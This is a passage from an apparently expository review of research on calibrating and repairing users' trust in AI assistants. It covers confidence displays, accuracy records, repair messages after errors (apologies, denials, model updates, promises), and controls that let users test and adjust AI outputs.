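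After each trial, the model changes b in proportion to the participant's surprise. Suppose a participant with the overconfident AI starts with b at 0.62 and w at 0.6, and the AI states 90% confidence. The participant then sees about an 87% chance that the AI is right. If it is wrong, b falls by 0.46 × 0.87, or about 0.40. If it is right, b rises by only 0.29 × 0.13, or about 0.04. One confident error therefore lowers trust about ten times as much as one confident success raises it, mostly because the participant expected the success.

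This explains how an overconfident system can gain trust and then lose it. The loss of trust was appropriate in this experiment because participants became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the city experiment, people who knew about the overconfidence rejected more good advice. One difference is that people in the dots experiment got 50 immediate results and had nothing else to think about. The AI's confidence also separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy. A doctor who doesn't get immediate results may trust an overconfident assistant, or doubt an underconfident one, for a long time.

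### Accuracy records, strengths and weaknesses

Results that people have seen seem to influence them more than the AI's claims. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer was right, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. A record of the AI's past accuracy gives some of this evidence to users who haven't watched it work, or who stopped watching after an early error.

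A record of past accuracy needs to include enough cases of the relevant kind. If an assistant was right in 18 of 20 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If it was right in 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%. An overall record can also hide important differences between kinds of cases, as with the assistant in the first section that was much better on skin conditions than on heart conditions.

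Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared showing users an AI's overall accuracy with showing them more specific information. They asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group had no help. The others saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time, either alone or with one of three additions: its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for people similar to the one being judged. To calculate the last of these, the researchers trained a second program on the AI's mistakes, which sorted people into groups and recorded how often the AI was right in each.

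The researchers chose the AI's mistakes so that the confidence or group accuracy was below 80% in half of them, which gave a fair warning, and misleadingly high in the rest. The table shows the odds that participants' answers matched the AI's, relative to the odds for participants who saw only the prediction. Odds are the chance of a match divided by the chance of no match, and a value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

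| Display | Participants' accuracy | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice with a fair warning | Odds of following wrong advice with a misleadingly high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Confidence in each prediction | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

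Showing the overall figure looks like persuasion, because it raised acceptance of right and wrong advice by about the same proportion and left accuracy almost unchanged. The rises for wrong advice weren't statistically significant, however. The two case-by-case displays helped people accept right advice, and resist wrong advice when the warning was justified. Only the groups shown these two displays did significantly better than people without help, who were right 78.0% of the time.

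The same displays made people more likely to follow wrong advice when the figure was misleadingly high. Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy for similar people calibrates trust slightly better than confidence does, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Accuracy may still be more useful to a doubtful user, because "right in 82.5% of similar cases" describes results that someone could audit, whereas a user can't easily check what "82.5% confident" refers to.

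### Marking the uncertain parts

A single confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which part may be wrong. A medical answer might be right about the illness and wrong about how long it lasts. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three levels of detail in showing uncertainty with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

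Shading each word to show how probable it was when the model wrote it increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and agreement with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. So the shading made the answers more persuasive without making people any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that a false statement can consist entirely of probable words, and a reader may assume that unshaded text has been checked.

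People who saw the reasoning diagram clicked on a source in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty display, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have let people judge reliability without leaving the page. That would be risky, because the diagram's scores came from the model itself and could be high for wrong answers. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

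Marks on the uncertain parts of an answer are therefore best used to show users which claims to check, with a source next to each marked claim, but they are a poor way to raise trust.

### General warnings

Most chatbots carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better for health advice. Of their 500 participants, 116 saw only the usual line. The rest first read cards about either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and each card included an example conversation. Some participants also read an explanation of why language models make such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations.

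The cards reduced trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards reduced it more than the general ones. Explaining the causes had no clear effect. But participants who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a language model. Their confidence averaged 3.85, against 3.97 for those who saw only the usual line, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After reading the cards, people who knew more about AI reported more confidence, while people who take less pleasure in analytical thinking reported less.

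The cards reduced people's preference for a language model over a web search for medical questions and for help with impairments, but not for emotional companionship. Some people evidently applied the warnings selectively, but Zhou and colleagues measured only what people reported, not whether they rejected wrong advice.

Such warnings may be worthwhile where people trust an assistant too much, but they encourage more doubt in people who already trust it too little. They also don't identify which answers people should doubt.

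### Choosing a display

Suppose a doctor distrusts an assistant that is highly confident about a skin condition. The confidence figure may not persuade her, since it comes from the system she distrusts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. It therefore makes sense to put the figure next to a record she can verify and a reason she can check:

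An AI system can show its confidence and past accuracy alongside its answer. For example, it could suggest a diagnosis of contact dermatitis with 90% confidence and show that it was right in 180 of the last 200 similar skin cases with a confirmed diagnosis. It could also give the user something to check, such as the rash following the line of the patient's watch strap.

If her own record on skin conditions is as good as the assistant's, though, her doubts may be justified.

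If the assistant's confidence and her trust are both low, there is nothing to repair. The display should leave her trust where it is and help her find a better answer:

For example, a diagnostic AI system could show pericarditis as a possible diagnosis with 55% confidence, along with its record of being right in 110 of the last 200 heart cases with a confirmed diagnosis. It could also show that the patient's description of the pain fits other causes, and that an electrocardiogram could help to tell them apart.

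The next step matters because the doctor may find the case hard too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier study in which confidence scores made people more selective about which advice they accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because the people and the AI struggled with the same cases. Telling the doctor that the assistant is weak on heart cases, instead of giving a general warning that it makes mistakes, also avoids lowering her trust in its advice about skin.

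Showing a confidence figure or a record of past accuracy requires knowing how often the assistant has been right. A designer who doesn't know this should leave both out and show only the evidence for the answer.

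## Repairing trust after an error

A doctor may stop relying on an AI assistant after seeing it make one error, even if it was right in 180 of 200 similar cases. The assistant, or the people who run it, can then try to win back her trust with a message about the error. Researchers studied such messages first between people, then between people and robots, and more recently with AI advice and chatbots. The experiments with AI advice and chatbots have had conflicting results about which messages work.

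### Five kinds of repair message

Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, surveyed 22 studies of human–robot interaction up to 2022. The most common repairs were apologies, explanations, promises and denials. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, added the announcement of a corrected model. A medical assistant that had given a wrong dose could use any of the five:

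| Repair | Sample sentence | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong dose." | The assistant regrets the error and was at fault |
| Explanation of the error | "I took the dose from last year's guideline." | The error had this cause |
| Promise | "I'll get the dose right next time." | Future answers will be better |
| Denial | "The dose was right for the weight entered, so the weight must be wrong." | The fault lies elsewhere |
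| Model update | "A corrected model has replaced the one that made this error." | The system has changed since the error |

Real messages often combine these. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot gives a long explanation for a wrong delivery. It attributes the error to a smudge on its camera, then adds, "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again". The researchers classed this message as an explanation, but it also reports a repair and makes a promise. If the message restored trust, it would be unclear which part was responsible.

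### Failures of competence and of integrity

Users can lose trust because they think a system is bad at its job or because they think it is dishonest. Peter Kim and colleagues drew this distinction in 2004 in research on trust between people. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) summarises it as the difference between competence failures, which come from inability or error, and integrity failures, which come from dishonesty or a moral lapse.

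A single dishonest act is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a single mistake is of incompetence. Good accountants sometimes add up a column wrongly, so one wrong total is weak evidence of incompetence, but honest accountants don't steal, so one theft is strong evidence of dishonesty. An apology admits fault, which reduces trust in the accountant only a little if the fault was a wrong total but a great deal if it was theft.

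*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining a failure as an error restored people's belief in their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a choice restored only their belief in the partner's ability. The results were similar for human and robot partners. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that integrity failures did more damage to moral trust, while competence failures affected trust in the robot's performance.

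Users of a language model may disagree about which kind of failure they have seen. When a chatbot invents a citation, a user who knows how such models work may see a competence failure, because the model produced plausible text without checking it. Another user may feel that the chatbot lied, and a message about improved accuracy won't do much to reassure them.

A system can also look dishonest when it has done nothing wrong. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined one request for help because it was rescuing someone else. Half of the players saw only "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. Trust initially fell from about 8 out of 10 in both groups to 4.3 without the explanation and 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 without the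 explanation and 7.9 with it.

This is a good case for repairing trust, because the players had misjudged the robot and the explanation gave them the fact they were missing. But the comparison message was curt, so the players may have been reacting partly to its rudeness. Scores on the longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, also fell by similar amounts in both groups, by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it.

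### The pooled evidence from robots

A 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert combined the results of 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants. Each study included a group that received no repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that repair messages had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

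The good result for explanations is surprising, because the earlier review had found little support for them:

| Repair | Studies where it restored trust | Studies where it didn't | Studies where it reduced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Counting studies in this way can hide a small effect, because many small studies will miss it. Suppose an explanation raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect. A study with 85 people in each of two groups would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Most such studies would therefore count as failures, but a meta-analysis that combined them could still detect the effect.

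The effect could also be large in some situations even though the average is small, since the studies covered tasks as different as driving, moving packages and leading people out of a building. Still, the average is a sensible starting point, and designers should have good evidence before expecting much more from a message. The review covered physical robots and excluded chatbots, so the size of the effect may differ for an assistant on a screen.

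### A model update and four other responses

Pareek and colleagues tested four of the five responses to an AI's errors, leaving out explanations, and included a group that saw no message. They asked 300 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified pictures. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Participants could easily spot mistakes about familiar pictures, such as circles or cats. When the pictures showed invented shapes or obscure animals, such as the markhor, their judgements of the AI's answers were no better than guessing.

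The AI was a simulation whose accuracy changed over the 30 pictures:

1. It was right 80% of the time on the first ten pictures, to build trust.
2. It was right 20% of the time on the next ten. Trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale for shapes, and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals.
3. Participants saw one of the four messages or none.
4. The AI was right 80% of the time on the last ten pictures, whichever message they had seen.

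Each message acknowledged that the participant's trust had fallen and ended with the hope that they could trust the AI again. Pareek and colleagues compared trust at the end of the experiment, adjusting for each participant's earlier trust. The values in the table are calculated from the differences they report, with the group that received no message set to zero.

| Message | Difference in final trust, shapes | Difference in final trust, animals |
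|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The model update was significantly better than no message, a promise or a denial. Apologies ranked second and were significantly better than denials, but Pareek and colleagues report no significant advantage over no message, so the evidence for apologies is weaker than their rank suggests.

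Participants' comments help explain the differences. Some found the apologetic AI regretful and gave it a second chance, while others said a machine has no feelings to apologise with. People who had watched the AI make obvious mistakes found its denial deceptive, so the denial may have made the AI seem dishonest as well as incompetent. The update, by contrast, led one participant to stop suspecting the AI of giving wrong answers on purpose.

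The update message raised trust higher than it had been after the first ten pictures, although the AI was no more accurate than it had been on those pictures. Pareek and colleagues treat this as a success, but it could equally be overtrust, unless participants had trusted the AI too little at the start. There was also no model to update. The researchers added a six-second delay to make the update seem real, and the planned rise in accuracy then made the claim look true. They didn't test what happens when an announced update brings no improvement.

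The experiment also doesn't show whether the messages improved anyone's decisions, because Pareek and colleagues compared the messages by their effect on trust ratings, not on how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Participants did use the AI's performance as a guide. The odds that they would agree with it about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high when it had just identified a familiar one correctly. But they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar pictures, so more trust would probably have led them to accept more of both.

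### Newer experiments with chatbots

Three later experiments tested ways to repair trust in conversations or with answers from language models. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, simulated an online shop's customer service. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed people a language model's answers to trivia questions at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant.

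| Experiment | Error | Responses tested | Compared with | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konopka and Wiesche, 357 people | The chatbot misunderstood a request or failed to understand it | Apology, explanation, alternative options, questions to the user | No repair | All except questions raised it |
| Martell and colleagues, 68 people | The third of 20 answers was wrong | Confidence scores, an explanation of the system's abilities, user feedback and control | One another | No difference |
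| Klein and colleagues | The assistant made mistakes in guiding the building work | Messages about the mistake, early or later | No repair | Messages raised it, and early ones tended to work better |

Konopka and Wiesche found no overall difference between human-like repairs, such as apologies, and system-like ones, such as explanations. An illustration that TU Dortmund published with a later article on the same strategies shows a system-like explanation that lists words with scores, such as "Jeans: +0.78" and "Cap: −0.13", apparently to show how each word affected the chatbot's interpretation of the request. A customer can at least see which word the chatbot misread.

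Asking customers questions may have failed to raise trust because it left them some of the work. Konopka and Wiesche found that repairs the chatbot made on its own were more effective than those that needed the user's help. But a chatbot that hasn't understood a request should usually ask. If designers chose repairs by trust ratings alone, they might replace useful questions with confident guesses.

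Martell and colleagues' result doesn't show that repair fails. Everyone in the experiment received one of the three responses, so all three may have helped equally or none may have helped. With about 23 people per response, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between them.

In the experiment, trust fell immediately after the wrong answer and then rose along a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, trust rises by the same amount each time the number of later answers doubles, so it gains as much between the first and second answers as between the eighth and sixteenth. Participants' ratings of the answers' reliability recovered much faster than their trust in the model, so they could evidently see that an answer was good and still be wary of the model. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may do permanent damage, but 17 later questions are too few to show this, especially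 since trust was still rising.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Klein and colleagues compared messages with silence, and almost any acknowledgement may work better than ignoring the mistake. Martell and colleagues compared three responses with one another, which makes an advantage much harder to show. Pareek and colleagues also used silence, but their AI became more accurate at the same time as the messages appeared. That improvement could rebuild some trust in every group, leaving less for a message to restore.

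How clearly people can see an error matters more for denials than for other repair strategies. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denials, justifications and promises all restored trust in a robot. Esterwood and Robert suggest that earlier findings on denials conflicted because a denial works only when people have some doubt about what happened. In their review, denial worked in the study that used audio descriptions and failed in the one that used video. Pareek's participants had no such doubt, because they could see that the AI had called a rectangle a circle. If this account is right, false denials are most harmful when people can't check them, because that is when denials work best.

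The severity of the error also matters, and can range from a harmless wrong answer to a trivia question to a wrong dose that hurts a patient. One study in Esterwood and Robert's review found that explanations became less effective as failures became more serious, but few others measured severity. Two experiments that seem to disagree about apologies may therefore have tested them after errors that differed greatly in severity.

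Esterwood and Robert found conflicting results on whether it matters if an explanation comes early or late. A study with 39 people found that it did, and one with 18 found that it didn't. Results can also depend on when researchers measure trust. If Webb and colleagues had stopped measuring straight after the robot's refusal, they would have concluded that the explanation hardly helped.

Experiments have also produced conflicting results about who should take the blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study with 37 people, participants rated AI agents that accepted blame as more intelligent and likeable than agents that shifted it to others. Webb and colleagues cite a navigation experiment in which a robot regained the most trust by blaming outside factors. The agent's appearance may explain part of the difference. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, describe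 research in which human-like agents did better by blaming themselves and machine-like agents by blaming their circumstances. However, designers shouldn't decide what an agent blames based on the effect on users, since the cause of an error is a matter of fact.

Users' trust ratings can contradict their behaviour. In the experiment on robot voices, participants' choices in a game showed more trust in a modern synthetic voice than in the robot's default voice, but their questionnaire answers showed the reverse. A repair message might likewise improve ratings without changing reliance, or it might make reliance worse, as happened when apologies from Perkins and colleagues' rescue robot led more players to accept finds that would have lowered their score.

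### Which apologies people prefer

Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies. A *rote* apology said only "I'm sorry", an *explanatory* one added the cause of the error, and an *empathic* one described the error's effect on the user. Participants read about three errors: a reservation time in the wrong time zone, an invented citation, and a suggestion of nursing or teaching to a woman interested in engineering. Every apology came with the same successful correction.

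Participants liked explanatory apologies best overall, and their preference was clear for the reservation error. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology. The explanatory apology attributed the bias to stereotypes in the training data, which some participants saw as an excuse. For the invented citation, no difference between the apologies was statistically significant.

The chatbot's explanation for the citation error may have failed to reassure users because it was so honest. The chatbot said that it generates text from patterns in its training data without checking it, and then offered another paper. The second paper could be wrong for the same reason, so a careful reader has good reason to look it up. Across all three errors, about 7% of the reasons for rejecting an explanatory apology were that the explanation made the chatbot less credible. An accurate explanation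 can therefore be useful even when it lowers trust.

Some people only want the correction. In 61% of the reasons they gave for choosing a rote apology, people mentioned that it was short and direct, and the most common complaint about both longer kinds was that they included unnecessary information. People who enjoyed chatting casually with chatbots tended to prefer empathy, while those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot tended to prefer explanations.

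These preferences don't show which apology restores the most trust, let alone which leads to better decisions. Participants read about a fictional user, compared two apologies side by side, and then watched her accept the correction with thanks. They said they were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the reservation error than after the invented citation or the biased advice, so the kind of error also seems to affect future trust.

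### When the errors continue

Repair messages lose their effect as errors accumulate. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that none of the repair strategies in a 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert fully restored trustworthiness after a robot's third mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises similar evidence for apologies, explanations and promises.

Much of the loss of trust after an error is reasonable. Suppose a user thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. A good assistant makes errors 10% of the time and a poor one 40%, so each error quadruples the odds that the assistant is poor.

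| Errors in a row | Chance that the assistant is poor | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 80% | 66% |
| 2 | 94% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 60% |

Each right answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. The user needs four right answers to make up for one error, and 11 to make up for three. Trust can therefore recover slowly after an error because the user is reasoning soundly, even if they don't remember failures more than successes.

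An apology doesn't change this calculation, because good and poor assistants can apologise equally well. An explanation can change it by showing that the error had a narrow cause. For example, if the assistant misread brand names, the user has reason to doubt its answers about prescriptions that use brand names, but much less reason to doubt the rest. A genuine model update changes the calculation most, because the earlier errors came from a system that is no longer in use. This may be one reason Pareek's participants responded so strongly to the update. But the user needs evidence that the new model is better, and if errors continue, a second announced update should raise trust less than the first.

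Correcting an error can provide evidence of competence. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* reports that the most effective way to repair trust after a competence failure is to show that one can find and fix the problem. It also describes an experiment in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents that made none. The risk is that people may end up trusting the less accurate system more.

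Compensating users for an error can also repair their trust. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most effective of the repairs tested after a robot failed repeatedly, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot again. If a shop's chatbot gives a wrong delivery date, a refund can make up for the error, but it doesn't make the chatbot's next date more likely to be right. A customer who is happy with the refund should still check that date.

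### Promises that a language model can't keep

Promises are especially risky when errors continue. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues studied repeated failures by a robot whose words didn't match its non-verbal signals, and tested apologies that included warnings or promises. *WSM-Aware HRI*, drawing on research on such failures, reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs.

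A further problem is that a chatbot built on a language model often can't keep the promise. The model computes each reply from the text it is given and from its *parameters*, the numbers that developers set by training it. A user's correction becomes part of the text but doesn't change the parameters, so it can influence later replies in the same conversation but is normally absent from the next one. Some products save notes and add them to later conversations, which can preserve a fact or a preference but doesn't make the model better at arithmetic. Developers may also use conversations to train a later model, but the chatbot can't predict whether they will use this one or whether doing so will fix the error.

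Whether a promise can be true therefore depends on its wording and on the product:

| Promise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "I'll be more careful in future." | Something outside the conversation must change the model or its instructions |
| "I'll use kilograms for the rest of this conversation." | The correction must stay in the text that the model processes, and the model must follow it |
| "I've saved a note to use kilograms." | The product must have a memory feature, and it must have stored the note |
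| "The clinic now checks every dose for unit errors." | Someone at the clinic must have added the check |

The first promise sounds the most natural but has the least to support it. It can also persuade people by making them falsely believe that the AI can learn. One of Pareek's participants trusted the AI more after its promise because it "seemed like it was learning", but the simulation couldn't learn. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, 14% of comments about the invented citation and 10% of those about the reservation expressed a belief that the AI could improve over time. One participant expected the chatbot to "learn and make sure it does not make the same mistake again".

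People who hold this belief may stop checking for the error they just found. A chatbot that can't remember past conversations should therefore limit its promise to the current one and tell the user what to do next time: "I'll use kilograms from here on. In a new conversation, please give the unit again." The chatbot may still use the wrong unit later in the same conversation, because language models sometimes lose track of instructions when a conversation is long.

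A promise from the chatbot can also hide who is able to fix the problem. *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) sets out an argument that robot apologies may harm society by leading people to hold the wrong party responsible. If a hospital's assistant keeps apologising for wrong doses, staff may blame the assistant instead of reporting the fault to the hospital or the supplier. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, though, 31% of comments about responsibility attributed control to the humans behind the chatbot. A message from the hospital that names the team responsible gives staff someone to contact if the error returns.

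### A worked repair message

Suppose a doctor has stopped using a hospital's prescribing assistant because it missed two drug interactions last week. The assistant might apologize and promise to improve: "I'm sorry for the mistakes. I'm always learning, and I'll do better next time." This gives her no reason to think the next check will be more reliable, and she still doesn't know whether the assistant missed anything else.

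The hospital's software team investigates and finds that the assistant had ignored some medicines entered by brand name. The team fixes the fault, repeats the affected checks, and tests the new version on prescriptions with known interactions. It can then send her this message:

> The assistant missed a dangerous interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin in two of your patients because it didn't recognise the brand name entered for simvastatin. We're sorry. We ask you to review both patients' prescriptions today. The fault affected 14 of the 212 checks you ran between 1 and 9 March. We have repeated all 14 and found no other missed interactions. We updated the list of brand names on 9 March. In a test on 60 prescriptions with known interactions, all entered by brand name, the new version found 57, up from 41 with the old version. The assistant can still miss interactions, and it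 doesn't read medicines recorded only in your free-text notes. You can reach the prescribing software team on extension 4410.

The apology is brief and comes from the people responsible for the software. The cause is narrow enough for the doctor to see which checks it affected, and she can compare the two named cases with her own records. The test result gives her a reason to trust the new version more than the old one, but it also shows that the new version missed 3 of the 60 interactions. If the assistant had also sent the prescriptions to a pharmacy, the team would have to stop or reverse those orders too.

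The hospital can send this message only because its team found the cause of the error. If the team hadn't found it, the hospital should say so and advise the doctor to check every interaction another way for now. The hospital shouldn't ask the language model for the cause, because the model could produce a plausible explanation whether or not it was true.

A general chatbot usually has no such team to investigate each error, so its message has to claim less. For the invented citation, it could be:

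> I can't find the article I cited, and I may have made it up. I've replaced it with one that appears in the journal's online index, linked here. I haven't checked the other four references, so I recommend looking each of them up before using it.

This version is appropriate only if the chatbot has searched the index and found the new article there. If it can't search, it should withdraw the citation without offering another.

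## Letting users test, correct and undo

In the repair message in the last section, the hospital said that the new version of the prescribing assistant found 57 of 60 known interactions. The doctor can check this only if the hospital lets her run the 60 prescriptions herself and add some of her own. Controls of this kind change what the user can do without changing how the assistant describes itself. They might let her practise on cases with known answers, edit the output, preview an action before it happens, or reverse it afterwards.

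Controls for testing, correcting and undoing an assistant's work can give a doubtful user evidence or protection even if she believes nothing the assistant tells her. But they can also lead people to accept more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

### Practice works only with the answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn about an adviser from experience. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answer after each conversation.

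The adviser was an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Some participants in the fourth talked to another person instead, and the table leaves them out. On the first four questions, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, they had it argue against the participant's own answer and counted how often participants switched.

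| Experiment | Learned the right answer each time | Fifth question | Switched, if the adviser had always been right | Switched, if right half the time | Switched, if always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | One they were unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | One they were unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | The correct answer they were surest of | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
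| 3 (97 people) | No | The correct answer they were surest of | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 people) | Yes | One they were sure of | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

With feedback, people relied on the reliable adviser far more than on the unreliable one. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row didn't make people rely on the adviser less. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it shows only that people failed to tell the two advisers apart, not that they preferred the one that was always wrong.

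The 67% who switched in the third experiment gave up a correct answer, because the fifth piece of advice was wrong for everyone. Switching was still reasonable, since they had just seen the adviser get four out of four right and had learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. The feedback accurately showed participants that the adviser had been reliable, but it also made them more likely to follow its first mistake. A good record justifies more trust on average, but users still need some way to check individual answers.

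People sometimes follow an adviser even when they know it is bad. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them switched to its answer on a question they were unsure of. About 40% would have switched by chance.

People did notice some falsehoods without help. In the third experiment's first four conversations, participants without feedback who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they were no warier of the unreliable adviser by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Pooling the experiments, the researchers also estimated that true arguments persuaded people who were 90% sure of their answer about 17 percentage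 points more often than false ones did, but people who were 50% sure only about one point more often. People mostly consult an assistant about things they don't know, where their own judgement protects them least.

Conversation itself was persuasive. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation switched on the last question, compared with 17% of those who got only a one-line message naming an answer. The adviser's record also affected reliance on the one-line messages, so people could learn whether a source was accurate without any rapport. In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%. The language models were also more successful when they opened with flattery, though this is only a correlation. When participants knew that an adviser had been wrong, they thought an honest mistake was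 about as likely as a deliberate attempt to mislead them, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them.

When users can't check an assistant's answers, being right can't do much to earn their trust. If users accept more of its answers anyway, the cause is probably something like fluency or tone, which would help a bad assistant just as much. A company that offers career advice through a chatbot therefore can't treat growing acceptance as a sign that the advice is good.

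Trust also started high in these experiments and fell after errors, so undertrust was hardly a problem for people like these participants. But most of them were students, they earned nothing extra for right answers, and each had only five short conversations in one session. A doctor who has already stopped using an assistant may behave differently.

For such a doctor, the hospital can supply the missing feedback. It could give her 20 past cases in which later tests confirmed the diagnosis, and have her write down her own answer before she sees the assistant's. The cases should resemble the ones she will meet at work. With only 20 cases, though, an assistant that is right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of making no errors, so roughly one doctor in eight would see none and might expect none later. The hospital could add a few cases that it knows the assistant gets wrong, as long as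 it tells her it has done so, because otherwise she would think the assistant is worse than it is.

### Small adjustments, large changes in use

Practice with a system can lower trust, because people who see its mistakes may become reluctant to use it, a reaction called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts slightly.

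Participants predicted real high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model was available, and participants knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most had to commit either to their own forecasts or to the model's.

In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. The second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the forecasts. Among those who could not adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% with a limit of either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% with a limit of 2.

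Letting people adjust the forecasts reduced their errors as well as increasing acceptance, but the adjustments themselves don't seem to be why the errors fell. In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, saw their results, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, those who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2 percentiles on average and those who could adjust it by up to 10 missed by 17.9, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Those who adjusted freely missed by 20.3, and those who ignored the model missed by 24.5. The comparison is imperfect because people chose their own method, but free adjusters also did worse than people who had to use the model unchanged in the first round, when methods were assigned.

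So the option to adjust helped because it got people to use a model that was better than they were. If the model had been worse than its users, the same option could have led them to make larger errors. Adjusting a forecast by up to 2 percentiles can remove at most about a ninth of an average miss of 17.5, yet the option raised acceptance by 21 percentage points. This is a poor source of trust by Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, because the increase had nothing to do with the model's quality. Dietvorst and colleagues also found a similar increase, from 21% to 41%, when the forecasts came from another person, which suggests that people like to have some control over the result.

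The third study shows that this willingness can persist after people see forecasting errors. After learning how inaccurate their first ten forecasts had been, more than 80% of participants in every group chose to keep using the model in some form. Those who had been able to adjust it also thought more highly of it, relative to themselves, than those who hadn't. This may be partly because participants who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no mistakes of their own to compare with the model's.

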